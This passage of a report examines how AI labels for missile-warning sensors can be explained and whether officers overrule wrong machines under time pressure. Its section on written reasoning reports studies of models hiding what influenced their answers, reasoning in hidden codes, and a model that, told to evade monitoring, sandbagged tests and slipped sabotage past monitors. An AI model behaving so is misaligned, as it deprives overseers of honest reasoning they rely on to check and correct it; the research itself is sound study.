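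Early critics asked whether heat maps depended on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) scrambled a network's learned weights and checked whether the map changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but the popular Guided BackProp method failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depended on the images and the task, and Guided BackProp passed a modified version of the test. These checks are now mainly of historical interest, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

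Researchers now more often delete the pixels a map highlights and measure how fast the score falls. On 200 photographs of hand signs, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order made the predicted probability fall about 2.6 times faster than deleting them at random. A newer variant produced neater maps, tight around the fingers, but they were less faithful because the network also used the rest of the hand. *AgroVisNet* (2026) ran the same kind of test on photographs of diseased leaves, and random deletion lowered the score more than deletion guided by either of two maps. The leaf filled the frame, so the network could still use what remained. A test that restores the highlighted pixels instead did favour the maps. The dot of a missile plume resembles the hand, but the evidence in the plume's brightness curve is spread along its whole length, as it was across the leaf.

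*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent test, on software that spots AI-generated photographs in shopping reviews. It compared 17 explanation maps with one that coloured the image at random. A map passed only if deleting what it highlighted moved the detector's score reliably more than deleting what the random map highlighted. Twelve maps passed on partly edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones, but no variant of Grad-CAM passed on either. The Grad-CAM variants took under 0.2 seconds each. The map with the strongest result on generated photographs, which blanks out one part of the image after another, took 45 seconds. Two of the researchers' own methods passed both tests in about 0.15 seconds, though by a smaller margin.

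Those timings overstate the obstacle because Kuturin and colleagues used a large image model. A small network for a 60-point curve might run in a millisecond, and the 56 extra runs would then take less than a tenth of a second. The instability of the results is harder to fix. On an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, none of the maps did better than the random one. On that version, filling the deleted areas with an average colour instead of a blur also turned one family of maps from better than random to worse.

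An officer who doubts the label will want evidence for the alternative, but maps are worse at showing it. *PhaseWin* (2026) tested several methods on cases where a model had chosen the wrong class. All of them scored lower when highlighting evidence for the correct class than when explaining the wrong choice, because the network had made little use of the evidence for the correct class. For the gas fire, a map would therefore be better at showing why the model chose "missile" than at showing evidence of a fire.

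### Dividing the credit among the inputs

SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, can give the location its share of the credit. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every combination of the other inputs, and v(S) is the score when the program knows only the inputs in S. In words, it adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when input i arrives.

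Suppose the program gives the gas fire a score of 10% with no inputs, 30% with the curve alone, 10% with movement alone and 60% with location alone. The score is 37% with curve and movement, 90% with curve and location, 67% with movement and location, and 97% with all three. SHAP then assigns 56 points to location, 26 to the curve and 5 to movement, which add up to the rise from 10% to 97%. An officer who read "location 56, curve 26, movement 5" could object that the label mostly reflects where the heat is.

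The result depends on how SHAP leaves out an input. Usually it replaces the input with values from a set of comparison events. If an engineer picked comparison events that all happened at this missile field, replacing the location would make no difference. The starting score would be 60%, and SHAP would credit 30 points to the curve, 7 to movement and none to location. The network and the fire would be the same, and the shares would still add up exactly, but the explanation would no longer give the officer a reason to object. The display would have to name the comparison set, and the set should include heat sources from many places.

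*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers test faithfulness by checking that the shares add up, a test that SHAP and similar methods pass automatically. Others remove the inputs with the largest shares and measure how much the score falls, or keep only those inputs and measure how much of the score remains. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

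Exact SHAP runs the model once for every combination of inputs, which is 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. At a millisecond a run, ten inputs take about a second and 20 take about 17 minutes. Programs therefore either sample the combinations, which adds error, or group the inputs. Kuturin and colleagues did not time SHAP, but a second is a fair estimate for a plume that a person has already summarised in ten quantities.

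### Stored examples and models built to be readable

A program can also explain a label by showing similar past events, as Dichter's launch classifier does. For the gas fire, it might draw the new curve over the three most similar curves in its library, all from missile tests. The officer would see that the new curve matches the others for 20 seconds and then diverges. *Interpretable Time-series Classification on Few-shot Samples* (2020) adds typical short shapes, called shapelets, that distinguish one class from another, such as the dip when a stage drops away.

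A display of similar stored curves is faithful when the label comes from a vote among the examples shown, as it does in Dichter's tool. If a neural network chose the label and a separate search found the examples, they show what the curve resembles but not why the network called it a missile. The screen could look the same in both cases. Matching a 60-point curve against 10,000 stored ones takes about 36 million small steps, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

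A readable model makes the reasoning itself the classifier. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, train a network whose result is a formula about what a signal does over time, and they tried it on driving and on naval surveillance. For plumes, a formula might label a source as a missile if

it brightens throughout seconds 5 to 20, AND at some point before second 60 it has moved more than 10 km.

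The gas fire meets the first condition but not the second. The explanation is faithful because the program has no other grounds for its label. An officer could read it in about six seconds and know what to check.

However, some "readable" models are easier to read than others. *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes* (2023) reduces 1,126 possible features of a signal to the 21 that its final step uses. A researcher can study 21 features, but an officer spending two seconds on each would need 42 seconds. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) scores every moment of a signal and then combines the scores, so the highlighted moments are the ones used in the answer. The network that produces each score is still opaque, and some of its filters span at least 65 readings. On a 60-second curve read once a second, a highlight at second 12 could depend on any reading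 in the minute.

Rehman and Mondal also found that one common measure of faithfulness changed by a factor of 4.9 when they altered only how long they trained the network. A supplier could therefore quote a high faithfulness score that buyers could not compare with a rival's.

### Written reasoning from language models

A language model that drafts the assessment can write out its reasoning before it answers. For the gas fire, it might write that the heat rose quickly, that the rise matches a first-stage engine, and that the source is therefore probably a missile. Officers are used to reading arguments like this, so this kind of explanation is the easiest for them to accept and perhaps the most likely to mislead them.

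In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models disclose what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size.

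Hints that invited the model to agree with a person had one of the lowest rates, 53.9%. This kind of hint is worrying in a warning centre, where the file may already record that a general expects an attack. The exact figures are uncertain, since three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

It also matters whether the officer reads the model's working notes or only its final answer. Young searched for words acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working notes and 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats this gap as evidence that the two texts diverge on a large scale. Some of the gap may be harmless, because final answers are shorter and leave things out. But a display built for speed would show only the final answer, where the model is less likely to acknowledge what influenced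 it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not necessarily make reasoning unfaithful, because written steps can reflect what the model did without naming the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. This is a fair criticism of the measurements, but it is less help to an officer. If the location or a general's opinion tipped the label and the explanation left that out, the officer still needs to know about it.

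Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test closer to her needs, whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in age. Another model saw the first answer and predicted the second, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

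If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations did make their behavior easier to predict. They also helped more than explanations written by other, stronger models. But between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, chose not to swerve a car and said its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it swerved.

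Written reasoning is more reliable when the model cannot do the task without it. For example, a model that has to work out a trajectory in several steps must record those steps somewhere. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on 11 models from six families and found that it generally held. However, needing the steps did not make models any more likely to disclose a hint. The gas fire is a bad case because a model can infer "It is near a missile field, so it is a missile" without writing the inference down.

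*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then justify it, which hints can expose. Writing more words may give the model room to compute without the words describing the computation, which researchers look for by altering the text and checking whether the answer gets worse. Or the text may carry a hidden code, which rewording should break. No single test catches all three, and Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of tests.

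The newest models may be harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes slip sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI added that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, that it saw no sign of a hidden code, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible.

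Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, in which a model can do more of its reasoning internally before writing anything. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about rivals who might take the design further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. If a warning centre relied on written reasoning, a routine upgrade could make that reasoning much less useful, even though the text might read as smoothly as before. Buyers would have to repeat the faithfulness tests on every new version.

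A model's explanation can also take too long to read. If a model writes 2,000 words of reasoning at 75 words a second, the officer waits 27 seconds and then needs eight minutes to read it. A 30-word summary takes about seven seconds to read, but like the full reasoning, it may leave out the influence she is looking for.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal values instead of its explanation. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some fact from those values. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a study that used probes to find models that had settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that played no part in choosing it. A more ambitious method breaks the values down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one idea.

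Engineers could look for a feature in the plume classifier whose value rises whenever a heat source lies near a missile field. During the alarm, the program would reset that feature to its average and run the network again. If the score fell from 97% to 37%, the officer would have direct evidence that location was driving the label. The check would take milliseconds, but it would work only for features that had already been found and named.

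Tracing a model's internal steps is slow. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a language model in 2025 and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A plume classifier is far smaller than a language model and may be easier to study, though no public study has traced one this way. For now, this kind of inspection belongs in testing before the system enters service.

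The table compares the methods. "Est." marks the calculations above, which no experiment has checked.

| Method | What the officer sees for the gas fire | Measured faithfulness | Time to compute | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map, Grad-CAM type | Colour on the dot or the steep climb | No better than random in Kuturin and colleagues' test; mixed elsewhere | 0.14–0.18 s on a large image model | Not measured |
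| Heat map, blanking out parts | The same | Better than random on both image sets | 45 s on a large image model; under 0.1 s on a small one (est.) | Not measured |
| SHAP | "Location 56, curve 26, movement 5" | None found for signals like this | About 1 s for ten inputs (est.) | A few seconds (est.) |
| Stored examples | Three similar curves | Exact if they decide the label, otherwise unknown | Under 1 s (est.) | Not measured |
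| Readable formula | The two conditions, one of them failed | Exact by construction | Milliseconds (est.) | 6 s (est.) |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph of argument | Hints disclosed 25–39% of the time in 2025, 40–90% in 2026 | 27 s for 2,000 words (est.) | 8 minutes, or 7 s for a summary (est.) |
| Internal features | "Near missile field: high" | Insight into about a quarter of prompts, for a language model | Milliseconds once named (est.); hours to study one prompt | A few seconds (est.) |

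Computing time rules out very few kinds of explanation. The gaps are in the other two tests, reading time and accuracy, and they are worst for heat maps. Nobody has timed a warning officer reading a heat map, and a heat map can highlight the wrong part of the input.

### Readable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one would do. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input would be a copy of it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. She also disputed the claim that readable models are usually less accurate. One of her examples was a three-line rule, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as a commercial product used in American courts.

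*AI In The Line Of Fire* similarly argues that AI support for decisions on using nuclear weapons requires transparent models, so that people can examine the assumptions as well as the output and spot tampering.

The philosopher Alex John London answered the general case in the same year with an example from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because its benefits were clear. He argued that people should ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable where they will use it, and that demanding an explanation could lead them to choose a worse system. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues added in 2021 that existing explanation methods could not justify individual medical decisions, and that thorough testing was a better safeguard.

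Both sides agree that heat maps and similar explanations are poor grounds for trusting a particular label. They disagree about whether testing can replace understanding, which depends on whether the tests resemble real use. Kuturin and colleagues built a detector of fake photographs that scored 0.9999 out of 1 on photographs it had never seen. But the real photographs were stored in one file format and the fakes in another. When the researchers converted the fakes to the same format as the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254. The detector had mostly learned to recognise file types, and the first test did not reveal this because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs. If the detector had been a written rule that began "if the file is a JPEG", someone reading it would have noticed the problem.

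London's argument therefore works better for false alarms than for attacks, because a warning centre can test a model on thousands of real harmless events but on no real attack. Attacks have to be simulated, and a model that had learned some quirk of the simulator would pass every test its builders could run. Reading the rules of an interpretable model would reveal the quirk. But such a model is no better tested on real attacks than an opaque one, and a clear rule can still be wrong about how an enemy will behave.

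If a readable model is less accurate, it could miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. The earlier detector catches 99% of attacks, and at the crisis rate its alarms are 91% likely to be true. If a readable version caught 97.3%, its alarms would be about as reliable, but it would miss nearly three times as many attacks. If it instead raised twice as many false alarms, each alarm would be only 83% likely to be true. A buyer could not tell from a single accuracy figure which of these to expect.

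There is little evidence that explaining its answers makes a model less accurate on signals like these. The 97.3% figure relies on a 1.7-point gap that Rehman and Mondal measured across 85 sets of signals, where their small model averaged 81.0% accuracy and a larger one 82.7%. Both models highlight the moments behind their answers, so the gap comes from the difference in size, not from the explanations. The part of the larger model that provides the explanation makes up about 0.25% of its size.

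The clearest example of a drawback to interpretable models comes from physics. *Interpretable, calibrated neural networks for analysis and understanding of inelastic neutron scattering data* (2020) compared a complex network, which coped with noisy measurements but was hard to explain, with a simpler one whose reasoning physicists could follow. The simpler network got the experimental example right only after the researchers had subtracted the background and cleaned the signal with another neural network. If a warning centre did the same, officers could follow the classifier's reasoning but not the filter's, so they would miss whatever the filter had removed.

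Satellite work on methane leaks suggests the opposite. In *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026), a learned model proposes gas plumes, and a model based on the physics of how gas absorbs light then scores them. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone and found 157 leaks that earlier searches of two years of data had missed. The rule-based check described earlier would similarly pair a learned missile classifier with simple physics.

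A readable rule is sometimes unavailable because the sensor doesn't record the data it needs. Satellites have long found wildfires by looking for spots much brighter in one infrared band than in another. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) trains networks of less than a megabyte for a sensor that records only one band, which makes that comparison impossible. A readable model may therefore lose no accuracy if the sensor measures the right quantities, but lose a great deal if it doesn't.

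No public study appears to compare a readable and an opaque classifier on the same missile plumes. The Space Force could run one by training both on recorded events, setting them to the same false-alarm rate, and counting the launches each one missed. It would need roughly 1,000 real launches to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 99% detection rate from a 97.3% rate. At the five real events a month implied by Sodders' figures, collecting them would take more than 16 years. At the hundreds a month implied by Hayes', it would take less than a year, and the recordings may already exist.

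## Whether people overrule a wrong machine under time pressure

An officer who has the sensor readings, a faithful explanation and a list of alternatives can still accept a wrong label without checking it. No public experiment has measured this automation bias in nuclear warning crews, so the evidence comes from volunteers, students, cadets and pilots, and from air-defence crews who fired on their own side in 2003.

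### Telling cases apart, or just doubting more

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure the problem, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). If over-reliance falls, officers may have become better at spotting wrong warnings, or they may have become more reluctant to accept any warning. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates the two. Let H be the share of real attacks that an officer accepts and F the share of false alarms that she accepts. Then

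d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well she tells real attacks from false alarms, and a d′ of zero means that she cannot. The second, c, measures which way she leans. It is negative if she tends to accept warnings and positive if she tends to reject them.

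In the invented exercise below, officers judge 100 real attacks and 100 false alarms with each of three displays.

| Display | Real attacks accepted | False alarms accepted | Right answers out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 89 | 40 | 149 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Label, plus a notice that the software is often wrong | 60 | 11 | 149 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Label, plus a separate sensor check | 89 | 11 | 178 | 2.5 | 0 |

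The notice cut over-reliance from 40% to 11%, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, but the officers also dismissed 40 real attacks instead of 11 and gave no more right answers than before. Only the sensor check helped them tell real attacks from false alarms.

Making officers more doubtful of alarms can still be worthwhile when nearly every alarm is false. If ten of 1,000 peacetime alarms were real, officers who saw the plain label would confirm about 396 false alarms and dismiss one real attack, while officers who saw the notice would confirm about 109 and dismiss four. Commanders have to choose between these outcomes, and they can do so only if the experimenters report both kinds of error.

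The second opinions described earlier mostly changed c, because they made people follow an AI less often whether it was right or wrong. The house-price display that showed evidence for every option raised d′ from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, a real but small gain. Asking officers whether they trust the software would not reveal these effects. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, cites work in which the nature of the task changed how much people relied on advice but not how much they said they trusted it.

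### Explanations and confidence figures

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve the performance of the human-AI teams.

That result has held up fairly well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a warning officer does.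 Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the set shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an officer who could not read an infrared curve unaided would also be poor at deciding when to overrule software that reads it for her.

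In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI only, covering 420 papers, and find much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, from only 171 comparisons). Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. This doesn't show that explanations help people overrule a wrong model, because people can gain simply by accepting more advice from a good one. The comparison is also between different experiments, so other differences between them may account for the larger gains. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

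Explanations seem to help when they make checking the machine's answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations cut over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. Unlike a heat map, the yes-or-no sensor checks proposed earlier make a warning easy to check. Explanations may also make officers less likely to follow up, for example by telephoning the radar station. *Is That Clear?* reports earlier research in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask a chatbot follow-up questions.

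*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports the result that most weakens the case for the displays proposed in earlier sections. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a judgment from photographs with one from the car's specifications. Some participants saw the two judgments separately. The researchers arranged the cases so that the combined answer was right 75% of the time whether or not the two judgments agreed. People who saw that the judgments agreed followed the combined answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the judgments disagree made no difference to what people did.

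Agreement between independent infrared and radar channels is real evidence, unlike agreement in the car experiment, so officers should give it weight. But they might give the same weight to two ticks from a single model. People in the experiment also ignored disagreements, which is a more serious problem because an officer who disputes a label would often start from one. A display probably has to state what a disagreement means ("when these two differ, the label has been wrong half the time"), as the paper suggests. The paper also suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, but a warning crew needs to know when radar has confirmed a launch.

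Showing people an AI's confidence has had similar results. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that people followed an AI more when its displayed confidence was high, as they should, but that this did not make the joint decisions more accurate. To improve on the AI, a person must know something it doesn't in the cases where its confidence is low. As an earlier section explained, nobody can check whether the confidence figure for a real attack is right.

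### Deciding first

Another approach makes people think before they can rely on the machine. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these "cognitive forcing functions" to medicine and aviation, where checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a requirement to name an alternative diagnosis serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such measures with ordinary explanations of AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. One group had to press a button to see the advice, another had to give its own answer first, and the third had to wait 30 seconds. The measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People also tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it.

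A 30-second wait would use a quarter of a two-minute crew report, and half of the one spare minute when a submarine fires from close to the coast. Asking the officer for her own answer before showing her the AI's loses less time if she can look at the sensor checks while she decides. But experts who have already worked out an answer may then pay less attention to the AI, even when it is right.

### Adding a clock

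Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how the timing of AI advice affects decisions made under time pressure. Their volunteers played doctors who used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering, some saw them after giving a first answer, some had no help, and some had a random mix.

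In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster and over-relied on it more. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. The researchers think people use the advice as an anchor and adjust from there, and that time pressure makes them stop adjusting sooner. Other studies they review partly agree. One found that allowing more time weakened the influence of the AI's answer, while another found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and on when the clock started.

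An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had worked under the timer mostly kept the same habits after it was removed. In both experiments, people's over-reliance on the AI in the first half predicted their over-reliance in the second. When given a mix of kinds of help, people who over-relied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, but people who over-relied more did not. If officers differ as much, a crew's average could hide one member who accepts nearly everything the AI produces.

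A warning officer normally sees the machine's label first and has a deadline, the combination under which participants did worst. But the experiment showed participants all the aliens' symptoms and treatment rules, so a careful person could always work out the right answer. A warning officer may study the data carefully and still be unable to tell whether the label is right.

### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

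Two experiments by overlapping teams come closer to the military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a "team member" described as either an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the person could change her answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

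People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a modest background and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. The estimate for the most knowledgeable rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The measure also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it reflects willingness to take advice more than bias. Switching rose by about 3.5 percentage points in the harder rounds, which had shorter time limits and hid more of the aircraft, but the design cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

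People who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where an AI contradicted the person's first answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these cases and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

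Those percentages are shares of all the cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment. Together, the figures suggest that the AI was probably right in about half of the contradictions, and that both groups rejected right advice roughly eight or nine times out of ten. Over-reliance was a smaller problem here than people's attachment to their first answers.

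This is encouraging for military training, but there are other explanations. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, so the civilians had little basis for overruling the machine. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became familiar in between.

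The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, "had undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and preferring a tested system is generally sensible. In this experiment, though, well-tested advice was no more likely to be right. The same habit could be dangerous in a warning centre, because an officer would give extra weight to the errors of a fully certified system.

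Both experiments asked for the person's own answer before showing the advice, which is one of the forcing measures that reduce over-reliance, so they probably understate over-reliance when the advice appears first. They also could not test the opposite failure, in which the machine gives no alert and the person does not notice the event. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students with a highly reliable automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. The equivalent in missile warning would be a filter that removes the track of a real missile.

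### The Patriot crews of 2003

The closest real-world case is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can classify and fire at targets largely on its own. On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because standard practice was to default to the automatic settings.

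In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification request to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power. The crew had about one minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

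The crew lacked nearly everything that let American officers reject the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They had one radar and no direct line to anyone else's sensors. Their second source of evidence, the transponder, failed, and the failure seemed to confirm the warning.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's largely automatic operating procedure and the training that taught operators to trust its software. The Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

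This may not have been automation bias, because the crews did roughly what the army had told them to do. Even an officer with perfect judgment might have fired. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault.

They also cite an opposite case. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports a slightly different reading. The system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but men under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship, so they may have misread the data instead of overruling the system.

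### Long watches and repeated false alarms

Experiments on overruling machines last minutes, but a warning crew works whole shifts in which almost nothing happens. Norman Mackworth studied long, uneventful watches in the 1940s, after British airborne radar operators had begun to miss submarines late in their patrols. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

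People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images modelled on baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Later experiments by the same group attributed most of the increase to a shift in the criterion (c), which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. They could still tell images with a target from those without about as well, but they had come to expect no target and so needed more evidence to report one.

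People who see many false alarms learn to expect the next one to be false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites hospital figures showing that between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid and that nurses respond more slowly to real ones as a result. The paper proposes that sailors monitoring a submarine's cybersecurity display similarly learn which alerts are nearly always harmless and stop attending to them, and that they are busiest in the situations where a real intrusion would do the most damage. This idea has not yet been tested on sailors.

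Sodders counts 1,200 false alarms for every real event, so 99.9% of the potential missile events that Space Force crews track are false, a higher share than in the worst hospital. The new filter, which removes 80% of the false ones, would leave 240 for every real event, or 99.6%. But these are mostly stray tracks, which are different from a screen showing hundreds of missiles. The crews of 1979 and 1980 took such screens seriously even though they had been holding about two conferences a week on detections that came to nothing.

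A very good filter could make officers more likely to accept a false warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. Conklin and colleagues add that this complacency grows when people are handling several tasks. If software removed nearly all the false events, the few that remained would look more convincing, and officers would have had far less practice at rejecting them.

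### From volunteers to warning crews

Warning officers are trained, and the cadets' results suggest that training helps, but experienced professionals can still fail. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a message reporting an engine fire that the other instruments did not support. This situation resembles a false missile warning more closely than the experiments with car prices or aliens do. All the pilots who received the message shut down the engine. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared, so an officer's own account of what she checked may also be less reliable than a log.

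Warning officers work in teams, but a teammate may not catch a mistake. In 2000 Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as individuals on a simulated flight. A warning centre can make better use of teamwork, because its radar and satellite crews see different data, whereas two people in a cockpit look at the same instruments.

The effect of higher stakes is hard to predict. The maze volunteers relied less on a wrong AI when there was more money to win, and Mosier's pilots who felt personally accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. But severe stress narrows attention, and no laboratory can reproduce the belief that a city may be about to be destroyed. Officers may also pass on a machine's false alarm because they expect an inquiry to blame them more for dismissing a true warning on their own judgment than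 for following the system.

The missing experiment would test serving warning officers, in their usual crews, on copies of their own consoles. The software's label would appear first, and the crew would have two minutes to decide. During otherwise ordinary simulated shifts, some crews would unexpectedly get a false alarm, others a realistic attack, and others an attack that the filter had removed from the screen. Different crews would see the label alone, with an explanation, or with separate sensor checks. The researchers would record decision times and both kinds of error, and calculate d′ and c for each display.

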